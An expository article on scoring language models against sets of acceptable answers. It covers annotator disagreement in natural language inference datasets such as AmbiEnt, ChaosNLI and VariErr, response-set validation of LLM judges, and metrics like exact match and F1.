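# Scoring language models against several acceptable answers, and whether larger models are more sensitive to ambiguity

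## Why one correct answer per question is often a false assumption

Most benchmarks for language models list one correct answer per question and score a model by the share of questions on which it gives that answer. This works well for arithmetic but less well for questions about what ordinary sentences mean, where two careful readers can interpret the same words differently and both be correct. Some researchers therefore score models against several acceptable answers, and ask whether larger models are better at noticing that a question has more than one.

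Take a pair of sentences from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, who built a dataset of such items called AmbiEnt. The pair is "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Suppose the first sentence is true. If it means that John and Anna are married to each other, the second sentence is false. If it means only that each of them has a spouse, the second may be true or false. The linguists who annotated the pair accepted both answers, contradiction and neutral. Nine crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had to choose one answer, and they split five to four. The researchers then rewrote the first sentence so that only one reading remained, and asked again:

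| First sentence | Linguists' answer | Crowdworkers' votes |
|---|---|---|
| John and Anna are married | neutral or contradiction | 5 neutral, 4 contradiction |
| John and Anna are both married | neutral | 7 neutral, 2 entailment |
| John and Anna are married to each other | contradiction | 9 contradiction |

The two stray votes in the middle row are probably not careless, since "both married" suggests, without stating, that the two are married to other people. But most of the original disagreement disappeared after the rewriting, as it did across the ambiguous items that Liu and colleagues tested. Agreement on those items, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.12 to 0.67.

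### How a gold label is made

This example is a natural language inference (NLI) task. Given a premise, a person or a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) explains that the field uses an informal definition of entailment, looser than the one in logic. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Because the answer key is based on what people infer, it also reflects their disagreements.

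MNLI, one of the most widely used NLI datasets, illustrates how a dataset ends up with one correct answer per item. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) gave crowdworkers sentences from sources such as letters, novels and phone calls. For each sentence, a worker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. Four more workers then labelled each pair in the test and development sets without seeing which label the writer intended. If at least three of the five labels, including the writer's, agreed, that label became the gold label, the single answer that counts as correct. Items without a majority stayed in the published data with a dash in place of a gold label, with instructions to leave them out of standard evaluations.

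Only 1.8% of the items were marked with a dash for having no majority label, which with five votes and three labels happens only on a 2–2–1 split. All five workers agreed on 58.2% of the items, and about 40% have a gold label despite at least one dissenting vote. The answer key doesn't distinguish a 3–2 split from a 5–0 vote, so a model that gives the minority label in a 3–2 split gets no credit.

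Under this rule, the nine votes on John and Anna would make "neutral" the gold label. That result is fragile, because 45 of the 126 possible groups of five of the nine workers would give a majority for "contradiction".

Voting can also hide ambiguity by producing a clear winner. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined MNLI items for which other researchers had collected 100 labels each. They marked 124 items where the answer depended on the meaning of a word or phrase. On 18% of those, at least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label. In one example, annotators judged whether "technological advances" coming in waves implies that advances in electronics do too. 82 of them said it does, although it need not, since plenty of technology is not electronic.

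### Four reasons why annotators differ

Disagreement among annotators is alone a poor guide to whether an item should have several correct answers, because it has several causes. Researchers classify these causes differently, but four matter most for scoring: ambiguity, vagueness, attitudes and mistakes.

An ambiguous expression has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the stock example of "bat", which can mean the animal or the club. The entry distinguishes ambiguity from lack of detail. For example, "aunt" does not specify the mother's or the father's side, but it has only one meaning. A strict philosopher could argue that "are married" likewise has one meaning that does not specify the spouse. Liu and colleagues avoid this dispute by counting a sentence as ambiguous if its plausible readings lead to different NLI labels. This seems the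 right test for scoring models, since a difference in meaning that never changes an answer cannot change a score.

The instructions can be ambiguous too. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example "Berlin decided ...", in which an annotator could tag Berlin as a place or as an organisation (the government). Better guidelines would settle that case, but not what the speaker meant about John and Anna. The term "ambiguity" can be misleading here, because Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reserve it for unclear instructions and use "impossibility" for items that contain too little information.

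Vague words have no exact boundaries. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's MNLI items, a speaker complains that a venue, apparently a stadium, is too small and that about forty thousand people squeezed in. Asked whether it follows that the place "doesn't hold many people", three of the original five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. Everyone knows what "many" means, but no one can say at what number it begins. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible precise meanings are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas those of "bat" are far apart. In practice, an annotator can write out the two readings of "are married" but can't make a comparably short list for "many".

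Attitudes affect people's answers when a question asks for a judgement of value or feeling. Two people can read an insult in the same way and still disagree about whether it is offensive. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, cites an earlier analysis that found subjectivity was the dominant cause of disagreement in offensive-language data. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports substantial disagreement even among annotators with fairly similar backgrounds.

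Many cases have more than one of these causes. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may read it as a slur from the Second World War. The paper classifies this example as ambiguity, although the two readings come from a difference in cultural background.

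Some labels are simply mistakes, such as when an annotator misreads an instruction or clicks the wrong option. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to estimate how many. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items, choosing as many labels as they liked and writing a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged every label and reason, including their own, without seeing who had written it. On 37.6% of the items, at least one annotator rejected an answer of their own. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 when counting only labels that someone who had given them approved again, and to 1.28 when counting only labels that at least two of the other three annotators approved.

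Mistakes account for much of the variation, but not all of it. These 500 items came from a pool that researchers had selected because the original annotators disagreed, so the rates will be lower for NLI in general. It is also not always clear whether an answer is a mistake or a reasonable alternative. In one item, the premise gives a price as low as five or six cents for a newspaper insert, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. The annotator who had answered "contradiction" later retracted it, but two colleagues thought the answer made sense.

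Ambiguity is the clearest reason to accept several answers, because each reading has its own answer and nobody can tell which reading is right without more context. Vagueness is also a good reason, but only in borderline cases. Reasonable people may disagree about forty thousand spectators, but not about four. When annotators differ in their attitudes, whether to accept several answers depends on the benchmark's purpose. If the question is whether readers find a remark offensive, different answers can all be valid. If the guidelines define "offensive" by a fixed rule, an annotator who ignores the rule has made a mistake, and mistakes never justify a second correct answer. Accepting every label that any annotator chose is therefore too lenient, while accepting only the majority label is too strict.

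Sorting disagreements into these causes is hard. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue that ambiguity in the text itself is the most reliable sign of a genuine difference in interpretation, but concede that no established method separates it from the effects of poor guidelines or annotator habits. Mistaking the cause can also do harm outside research. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the task was more likely at fault.

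### Early estimates of how common the problem is

The most quoted figures date from 2019 and describe the datasets of that time. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who rated it on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If people differed only through random error around one true answer, their ratings should form a single bell curve. To test this, the researchers fitted two models for each pair, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. For 20% of these pairs, the flexible model had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Most pairs showed consensus around one answer.

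In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when given more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They call this result exploratory, and longer texts are also more tiring to judge, so it is weak evidence that context increases disagreement. It does count against the idea that adding context to isolated sentences would reliably resolve disagreement.

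Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, cite the 20% alongside a finding that 36% of the short-answer annotations in Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, differed significantly from the majority answer. They describe the 20% as examples that are "significantly ambiguous", but the experiment did not measure ambiguity directly. Slider ratings can form two peaks because a sentence is vague or because people draw inferences differently, as well as because it has two readings. An ambiguous sentence can also produce one peak if nearly everyone reads it the same way. The 36% is a share of annotations, not of questions, and will include some mistakes. Both figures are best read as historical evidence that the problem was not marginal, rather than as rates for current benchmarks.

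### What a model can be scored against

A model can be scored against any of three targets. The gold label is the single answer counted as correct, usually the majority vote. The label set contains all the answers counted as acceptable. The label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each answer. In the John and Anna example, going by the nine crowdworkers and the linguists, the gold label is "neutral", the label set is {neutral, contradiction}, and the label distribution is 5/9 neutral, 4/9 contradiction and 0 entailment.

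Bowman and Dahl describe the simplest remedy as keeping the gold label and discarding the disputed items. Such items are a problem because a model trained on majority labels learns to predict the vote, while a person who takes the same test reports a personal judgement. The model can therefore beat every individual human on these items without understanding the sentences any better. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) object in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* that discarding them loses information and hides what the task is really like. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the remedy hardly works for tests of harmful content, because the contested cases are a large part of what one wants to test.

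The choice between the other two targets, the full distribution of annotators' answers and a label set of reasonable answers, is less clear. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to predict the distribution, so that whoever uses the output can decide how to handle a disputed inference. Jiang and de Marneffe doubt that this is always the best target, because annotators can split in the same way for two reasons. They may all share one reading and be unsure whether the hypothesis is true, or they may hold different readings and each be certain. Guerdan and colleagues add that a distribution is a good standard for scoring only if the annotators resemble the people who will use the model and their votes are free of error. A label set avoids some of these problems, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable.

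### Three meanings of "sensitive to ambiguity"

The claim that larger models are more sensitive to ambiguity can mean that they are better at predicting the set of acceptable labels, at stating the possible interpretations, or at matching the distribution of labels that people give. A model can do any one of these without the others.

A classifier of the kind that Jiang and de Marneffe trained makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the three NLI labels. It can output "neutral" and "contradiction" for John and Anna, but it cannot state that the couple might be married to other people. It may have learned only that sentences of this sort tend to divide annotators. Conversely, a model could spell out both readings without being able to predict that people split five to four between them. Good results on gold labels don't guarantee that a model can predict such splits either. Pavlick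 and Kwiatkowski tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on items where its top answer agreed with the human majority. The gap between its probabilities and the human votes was still more than ten times what random sampling would produce.

The set of acceptable labels can conflict with the distribution of annotators' votes. In another AmbiEnt item, the premise is that a study found that "nearly half" of Americans favour gun control, and the hypothesis is that it found that half do. Linguists accepted both entailment (if "half" means about half) and contradiction (if it means exactly half). Crowdworkers cast six votes for contradiction, two for neutral and one for entailment. A model that reproduced those votes would give more weight to neutral, which the linguists did not accept, than to entailment, which they did.

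## How sets of acceptable answers are collected from people

Researchers can build a label set by asking experts to write out the readings of an item, by asking many people for one answer each and keeping every answer with enough votes, or by asking each person for all the answers that seem reasonable. These methods can give different results for the same item. In the gun-control example, linguists accepted entailment and contradiction, but keeping every label with at least 20% of the nine crowdworkers' votes would give neutral and contradiction.

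### Experts write out the readings

Liu and colleagues relied on experts for AmbiEnt, which has 1,645 items. They wrote 142 of these themselves or took them from linguistics textbooks and older datasets. The interpretation of some of these 142 depends on whether people act together or separately. For example, "Sam and Frank gave a talk" can describe one joint talk or two separate ones.

The other 1,503 items began as machine-written text. The researchers selected items from WANLI, an NLI dataset with two annotators per item, on which the two annotators had disagreed. They grouped each one with the four items that an NLI model represented most similarly, and asked InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, to write more sentence pairs related in the same way. One group contained sentences about the past, such as "When I was young, I was obsessed", which suggest without stating that things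 have since changed. A classifier then estimated the probability of each NLI label for every new item, and the researchers kept items with at least two labels at 5% or more.

Next, 37 linguistics students annotated 2,616 of these items. Two students independently chose one or more labels for each item. A student who chose several labels also had to rewrite the ambiguous sentence once for each label, so that only that label remained correct. Either student could discard an item that was offensive or badly written, which left 2,020 items. Some of the paper's authors then merged the two students' annotations, and could add a reading that both students had missed. After further discards, 1,503 items remained.

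In the finished dataset, 35.2% of the items have more than one label. This percentage doesn't show how common ambiguity is in ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous items. Their filter may also have missed some kinds of ambiguity, because the students never saw items that the classifier confidently gave a single label, even if those items had several readings. In a sample of 100 ambiguous items, the most common type of ambiguity, at 44.8%, was pragmatic, which concerns what a speaker means to convey beyond the literal words. Another 20% depended on the meaning of a word and 8.6% on sentence structure.

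The rewrites make it possible for other people to check the experts' work. Liu and colleagues gave ambiguous items to nine crowdworkers each, in three steps. A worker first chose one label for the original item. The worker then saw the ambiguous sentence alone, with three candidate interpretations, and marked each one as possible or not. Two candidates were usually the linguists' rewrites, and the third was a distractor that the researchers made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Finally, the worker chose one label for each version of the item in which a candidate replaced the ambiguous sentence. Three of the items show the pattern:

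| Item | Votes on the original | Votes after each rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car"; the cat was not hit | 7 neutral, 2 contradiction | "I'm worried": 9 neutral. "I'm sorry to share": 9 contradiction |
| Interesting seminars are on offer next quarter too; "there will be more interesting seminars" | 7 entailment, 2 neutral | "more seminars that are interesting": 9 entailment. "seminars that are more interesting": 9 neutral |
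| In March, a couple plan their wedding for "next December"; the wedding is next year | 3 entailment, 2 neutral, 4 contradiction | "December next year": 9 entailment. "the coming December": 9 contradiction |

In this experiment, kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after the rewriting, and the middle step helps explain why. Workers accepted 96.7% of the linguists' rewrites as possible interpretations, and on average 93.7% of the workers accepted all the readings of an item. A worker who had answered "neutral" about the cat would therefore usually agree, when asked, that "I'm afraid" can also introduce bad news. Most of the disagreement on these items came from allowing workers only one answer to a sentence with two readings, rather than from carelessness or different standards for what counts as entailment.

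Workers also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, partly because a sentence translated into Yoruba and back is often still a fair paraphrase. But this rate also suggests that people accept proposed interpretations rather easily, so the near-unanimous labels after rewriting are stronger evidence than workers' acceptance of the interpretations. Linguists had already judged all of these items ambiguous, so the rise in kappa doesn't show how much of the disagreement in NLI generally comes from ambiguity.

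The wedding item also shows a problem with single answers. Two workers chose neutral, which is wrong on both readings because the wedding is either next year or this year. They may have noticed both readings and picked the middle option as a compromise. If so, their votes record neither of the answers they found reasonable.

### Many people vote, and a cut-off decides

Expert annotation is slow and depends on a few people's judgement. The main alternative is to collect many votes per item. The best-known NLI dataset of this kind is ChaosNLI (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). *Embracing Ambiguity* (Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues, 2021) reports that ChaosNLI has 4,645 items with 100 annotations each. Of these items, 1,599 come from MNLI and 1,514 from SNLI, an older NLI dataset based on image captions. The rest come from a dataset in a different format.

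ChaosNLI also uses a selected sample. Its SNLI and MNLI items are ones on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed (Choi, 2026, *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*), so its rate of disagreement will be higher than in NLI datasets as a whole. Its annotators passed several rounds of screening and training, which should reduce careless answers.

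The 100 votes give a label distribution, which researchers must then convert into a label set. Jiang and de Marneffe did this for the MNLI part of ChaosNLI to train a classifier. If one label had more than 80 votes, they accepted only that label. If no label reached 60, they accepted every label with at least 20 votes. They chose 20 because that is how many votes remain when 80 people agree. They left out items where the leading label had between 60 and 80 votes, since it was unclear whether this was high or low agreement.

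The rule kept 893 of the 1,599 items, and 604 of those had more than one label. The excluded items, about 44% of the total, are the ones on which it is hardest to decide whether a second answer deserves credit. Neutral was in 572 of the 604 multilabel sets. The other 32 contained only entailment and contradiction, the labels the linguists gave the wedding and gun-control items.

The effect of the cut-off is easiest to see on a single item. In one MNLI pair, the premise is "What changed?" and the hypothesis is "Nothing changed." The question presupposes that something changed, so a reader can call the hypothesis a contradiction. A reader can also say that a question states nothing and choose neutral. The 100 annotators cast 4 votes for entailment, 76 for neutral and 20 for contradiction. Applying only a minimum share of votes, without the rule about leading labels, gives these sets:

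| Minimum share of votes | Label set |
|---|---|
| 4% or less | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| 5% to 20% | neutral, contradiction |
| 21% to 76% | neutral |

Contradiction got exactly 20 of the 100 votes, so one fewer would have put it below the 20% cut-off. A sample of 100 people is too small to settle such a close case. If exactly 20% of all possible annotators would choose a label, it will still get fewer than 20 of 100 votes about 46% of the time. Smaller panels are much less reliable. The original five MNLI annotators split three to two for contradiction on this item, so the official gold label is an answer that only 20 of the later 100 people chose.

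Jiang and de Marneffe also used MNLI items with only five votes, where they required at least two votes per label in disputed cases. This rule is much stricter than the previous one, although the two sound similar. A label that 20% of people would choose gets two or more of five votes only 26% of the time. The same answer can therefore be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how many people the researchers asked.

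### Votes cannot separate rare readings from mistakes

Collecting more votes would make the shares more exact, but it would not show why people chose each answer. If three people out of 100 choose an answer, they may have seen something that the other 97 missed, or they may have clicked the wrong button.

Several of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples show that vote counts can be a misleading guide to which answers are acceptable. In one, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, so the answer on a strict reading is neutral. Only 3 of the 100 annotators chose neutral, and the other 97 ignored the addition and chose entailment. Any usual cut-off would remove the strict answer. The example about technological advances that come in waves is less extreme, but a 20% cut-off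 would still exclude the neutral answer, which 17 people chose.

In another item, the premise states that "you can't do that in a skirt" and the hypothesis is "You can do anything in a skirt." This looks like a plain contradiction, and the linguistically trained annotators who were sorting items by cause found no source of disagreement in it. Even so, 23 people chose neutral, enough to pass a 20% cut-off. (The item would drop out under Jiang and de Marneffe's full rule, because 74 people chose contradiction.)

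Some popular answers have no clear meaning. One item pairs the question "Where is art?" with "What is the place of virtue?" The vote was 59 for neutral and 40 for contradiction, so Jiang and de Marneffe's rule accepts both. There is an accepted definition of when one question entails another, but they note that none separates neutral from contradictory pairs of questions. A model would therefore get credit for a distinction that the task has never defined.

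Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to get around this by collecting reasons as well as labels for their dataset, VariErr NLI. When the annotators reviewed their answers, a label with a single supporter could be kept if that person still found the reason convincing, while a more popular label could be rejected if its supporters no longer accepted their own reasons. This is a better test of whether a rare reading is acceptable than its share of votes. All 500 items are also in ChaosNLI, so researchers can compare the four annotators' reasons with the votes of 100 crowdworkers.

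A second round of judging still needs a rule for which labels to keep, because more survive if the annotator's own later approval is enough than if two of the other three annotators must approve. The stricter rule catches errors that an annotator fails to notice, but it also reintroduces a form of voting, since an annotator who sees an unusual but valid reading has to persuade colleagues who may not see it. With self-approval, annotators can repeat their own mistakes. The second round also makes the procedure expensive.

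Predicting from the text which items have several valid answers would be cheaper than asking people. Choi tested one version of this idea, using words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which change what follows from a sentence. Across the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, such features explained only a few percent of the variation in how much annotators disagreed. In the VariErr items, the share of labels that were errors did not differ detectably between hypotheses with and without these words. A program that looks for such words therefore cannot replace asking people what they meant.

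### Each person gives every reasonable answer

The linguists who worked on AmbiEnt and the annotators of VariErr NLI could choose more than one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, develop this approach into a general method and examine what goes wrong without it. They use "forced choice" for a request for one answer and "response set" for the full list of answers a rater finds reasonable.

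Developers often use one language model as a rater to judge whether another model's outputs are, for example, toxic, relevant or helpful, because human raters are slow and expensive. Before relying on such a model, they validate it by comparing its ratings with people's. They usually compare forced-choice ratings, which assumes that each output has one correct rating.

Guerdan and colleagues describe how a rater's considered view becomes a single recorded answer. Suppose the question is whether a comment is toxic, and the possible answers are Yes and No. The three possible response sets are only Yes, only No, and both. Let θ be the share of raters who would give each set after careful thought.

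The first is error, since a tired rater who would accept both answers may consider only one of them. Each entry in the error matrix, E, is the probability that a rater who would give the column's set of answers after proper thought actually has the row's set in mind. If nobody makes mistakes, E has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and leaves the shares unchanged.

The second is the forced choice itself. A rater with only one acceptable answer gives that answer, but a rater who accepts both has to pick. The forced-choice matrix, F, contains the probability of each pick, given the set that the rater has in mind. The shares of recorded answers, O, are then

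O = F(Eθ).

The second step can matter a lot. Suppose that nobody makes errors, and that 20% of raters accept only Yes, 20% accept only No and 60% accept both. A model rates the same comment many times, and its response sets have the same shares. People and the model differ only in how they answer when they accept both. In those cases, people give the comment the benefit of the doubt and answer Yes 10% of the time, while the model answers Yes 90% of the time.

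| Response set | Share (people and model) | People who then answer Yes | Model ratings that are then Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| only Yes | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| only No | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| both | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| **All ratings** | 100% | **26%** | **74%** |

The total is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.26 for people and 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.74 for the model. The majority answer is No for people and Yes for the model, so a standard validation would record a disagreement. But people and the model agree completely about which answers are reasonable, and 80% of the response sets include Yes in both cases.

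A model can also do well in standard validation and still be the wrong one to use. A second model might mark only Yes as acceptable in 26% of its ratings, only No in 74%, and never both. Its forced choices would match people's exactly, so standard validation would choose it over the cautious model. But if a company wants to flag comments that more than half of people could reasonably call toxic, the second model would miss this comment, since Yes is in only 26% of its response sets. The cautious model would correctly flag it.

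Errors tend to do less damage. If one in ten of the people who accept both answers overlooks No and has only Yes in mind, the three shares become 26%, 20% and 54%. The forced-choice total for Yes then rises from 26% to about 31%, a small change compared with the gap between 26% and 74%. Every model is compared with the same affected human ratings, so the error often doesn't change how the models rank. The lead author published a guide to the study's software under the paper's title, using the account name lguerdan. According to the guide, model rankings stayed stable even with hastily collected response sets, but careful human ratings still matter for measuring how good a model is in absolute terms.

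### Forced choices hide information that more votes cannot restore

Collecting more forced choices and comparing whole distributions, as ChaosNLI allows, is not enough to find out how many people would accept each answer. In the example, suppose a researcher has millions of votes and knows that exactly 26% of people answer Yes, and that people who accept both answers pick Yes 10% of the time. The share who would accept Yes could still be anything from 26%, if nobody accepts both answers, to 100%, if about 82% accept both and the other 18% accept only Yes.

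The 20 votes for contradiction on "Nothing changed" have the same weakness. They show how many people preferred that answer, but not how many of the 76 people who chose neutral would also have accepted it. A cut-off on forced choices therefore measures preference, although a label set is meant to record which answers are acceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. For each task, they compared the model that standard forced-choice validation would select with the one their response-set method would select. The model selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse. In an example from lguerdan's guide, the standard method ranked the best rater, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth. The guide describes such reversals as common across the tasks and sometimes severe.

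The 31% gap is the largest that Guerdan and colleagues found, and it depends on what counts as good performance. They judge a model by how well it does the job the ratings are needed for, such as deciding which outputs have a certain property. They count an output as having the property if more than a set share of raters include "has the property" in their response sets. Someone who treats the majority's single preferred answer as the truth would not accept this standard. But for questions such as toxicity, the response-set standard is usually more sensible, because a platform may want to act on a comment that most people could reasonably find toxic, even if they would narrowly prefer to call it harmless.

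Most existing datasets contain only forced choices. To use them, researchers can assume a probability that a rater who answered No would also have accepted Yes, and check whether their conclusions change as they vary it. In the example above, 26% answered Yes and 74% answered No. If 30% of those who answered No would also accept Yes, 48% of all raters accept Yes. If 40% would, the total is 56%. With a threshold of one half, the comment counts as harmless under the first assumption and toxic under the second. The true figure is 73%, but researchers couldn't work that out from the forced choices.

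Collecting some response sets is better than collecting none. According to lguerdan's guide, about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough to estimate the missing response sets reasonably well. For simple questions, a response set may be easier to give than a single answer, because the rater doesn't have to choose between two good answers. With many options it may take longer, and the guide says this extra burden needs more research.

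With response sets, whoever designs the evaluation still has to decide what percentage of raters, such as 10%, 20% or 50%, must include an answer for it to count as acceptable. But this percentage now has a clear meaning, the share of people who find the answer reasonable, and the designer can choose a threshold to suit the evaluation's purpose.

### Missing readings, unusual annotators and far-fetched interpretations

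None of these methods can guarantee that a label set is complete. AmbiEnt could include readings that both linguistics students had missed, but nobody checked how many were still missing. For 89.7% of the items, a majority of crowdworkers recognised every listed reading and confirmed its label, which is good evidence that the listed readings are real. But the crowdworkers judged only the readings they were shown, so their judgments are no evidence that the list is complete. The risk of missing readings is greatest for items with a single label, because these have no rewrites and the crowdworkers did not review them.

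Even experts disagree about when to add a second label. When four of the authors annotated the same 50 AmbiEnt items, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.65 on whether entailment applied and 0.62 on contradiction, but only 0.44 on neutral. Neutral is the hardest label to rule out because a cautious enough reader can nearly always say that a premise leaves some doubt. A model may therefore lose credit for adding or omitting neutral only because its answer differs from the labels of one group of experts.

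Response sets can also miss acceptable answers. A rater who doesn't think of the second meaning of "next December" will not tick the answer that goes with it, even if the instructions allow several answers. Asking people for reasons or rewrites makes them look more carefully, but it takes more time. In all three methods, a model's correct answer can be marked wrong because a label is missing.

The annotators may also differ from the people whose judgement matters. AmbiEnt relies on linguistics students and the paper's authors, who are trained to notice readings that other people miss. It covers only English, and Liu and colleagues point out that ambiguity can work differently in other languages. Turkish and Finnish, for example, have many more ambiguities in word forms. VariErr NLI relies on just four people. ChaosNLI has a much larger group, but its screening and training favoured people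 who could do the task as its designers intended. Adding annotators does not help if they all share the same background. A hundred American annotators might all accept "Cheesehead" as friendly, but a Dutch company would learn little from that about how Dutch people would take it.

There is no agreed limit on how unlikely a reading can be and still count. Some limit is necessary, because the rules of grammar allow far more readings than people notice. Liu and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of a collection of parsed sentences, in which 5% of the sentences had at least 650,000 analyses when every way that words like "every" and "some" could interact was counted. Asking annotators to list "plausible" readings leaves the limit to their judgment, and a cut-off on votes is more exact but equally arbitrary.

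The right limit probably depends on the use. A person who asks a chatbot to book a room for "next December" needs it to consider the two likely readings and no others. A fact-checker may need to consider less likely ones, because a speaker can exploit a reading that most of the audience would not notice. Liu and colleagues cite a claim that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before they can get parole. Depending on the listener's view of punishment, last place could mean the shortest time or the longest.

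## How answers are scored against a set of labels

Researchers need a rule for scoring a model's output against a label set or label distribution, and their choice of rule can change which system looks better. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) compared methods for training models on data with disagreeing annotators, and found that the methods' relative performance depended critically on how they were evaluated.

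### Scores for one answer and scores for a set

Four items are enough to show how the scores differ. Three are the versions of the John and Anna sentence, and the fourth is the AmbiEnt item about seminars.

| Item | Premise | Hypothesis | Label set | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | John and Anna are married | They are not a couple | neutral, contradiction | neutral |
| B | John and Anna are both married | They are not a couple | neutral | neutral |
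| C | John and Anna are married to each other | They are not a couple | contradiction | contradiction |
| D | Interesting seminars are on offer next quarter too | There will be more interesting seminars | entailment, neutral | entailment |

For each item, let g be the gold label and S the label set. A model gives either one answer, a, or a set of answers, M. Two scores need only one answer:

- gold-label accuracy = share of items on which a = g
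- any-match accuracy = share of items on which a is in S

Gold-label accuracy counts an answer as correct only if it is the one most annotators preferred, while any-match accuracy counts any acceptable answer as correct.

If the model gives a set, the strictest score is exact match, the share of items on which M = S. Leaving out one acceptable label costs as much as getting everything wrong. Per-item F1 is more forgiving. It combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are acceptable) with recall (the share of acceptable labels that the model lists). Writing |S| for the number of labels in S, and M ∩ S for the labels that M and S have in common, it is

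F1 = 2|M ∩ S| / (|M| + |S|),

averaged over the items. Macro F1 uses the same idea but works through the labels instead of the items. For each label, count the items where the model lists it correctly (TP), lists it wrongly (FP) and wrongly leaves it out (FN). The label's F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and macro F1 is the average over the three labels. A rare label therefore counts as much as a common one.

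Liu and colleagues add group exact match, which requires the model to predict the exact set of labels for an ambiguous item and for every rewritten version of it. In the John and Anna example, the model must answer {neutral, contradiction} to item A, only neutral to B and only contradiction to C. A model that has merely learned that annotators tend to disagree about sentences on marriage will fail, because it will still list two labels for the rewritten versions, which are no longer ambiguous.

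Now compare three models. One always gives the commonest reading, one predicts every set exactly, and one always lists all three labels.

| Score | Commonest reading | Exact sets | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-match accuracy | 100% | 100% | no single answer |
| Exact match | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Per-item F1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Macro F1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Group exact match on A, B and C | fail | pass | fail |

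The model that gives only the most common reading gets a per-item F1 of 1 on items B and C. On A and D it lists one of the two acceptable labels and gets 2/3, so its average is 0.83. The model that lists every label gets 0.8 on each of A and D and 0.5 on each of B and C, for an average of 0.65.

Any-match accuracy gives the same score to the model that never notices a second reading and the one that finds them all, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to ambiguity. Gold-label accuracy is worse. If the model with the exact sets must give one answer and picks at random from its set, it will match the gold label on only 75% of these items on average, while the model that always gives the most common reading will score 100%. Any-match accuracy is still useful for ensuring that models aren't penalised for reasonable answers.

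The choice of score also affects how real classifiers rank. Liu and colleagues tested several on AmbiEnt, all built on the language model RoBERTa-large. One scored each label separately and had the best macro F1, at 72.5%. Another chose directly among the possible label sets. Its macro F1 was slightly lower, at 70.7%, but it predicted the exact set for 43.6% of items, against 35.1% for the first. Its group exact match was also higher, at 37.8% against 19.1%. A third classifier, trained on the data of Jiang and de Marneffe, had a macro F1 of 63.2% but an exact match of only 15.8%.

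Two classifiers can also have similar overall exact-match scores but do well on different items. Jiang and de Marneffe compared a classifier trained on label sets with one trained on label distributions. They converted the second classifier's output to sets with a 20% cut-off. Overall, the two scored almost the same, at 59.4% and 58.6%. But the classifier trained on distributions was better on items with one label (77.9% against 69.2%) and much worse on items with two (30.2% against 46.2%). Studies of ambiguity should therefore report exact match separately for items with one label and items with several.

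### What guessing earns

Accepting more answers makes guessing easier. A model that picks one of the three labels at random has a 1/3 chance of matching the gold label. Its chance of matching any label in the set is |S|/3, which is 1/3 for items B and C and 2/3 for A and D. Random guessing on these four items therefore gives an expected any-match accuracy of 50%, against 33% for gold-label accuracy. If a benchmark switches from gold-label to any-match accuracy, part of any rise in scores comes from easier guessing.

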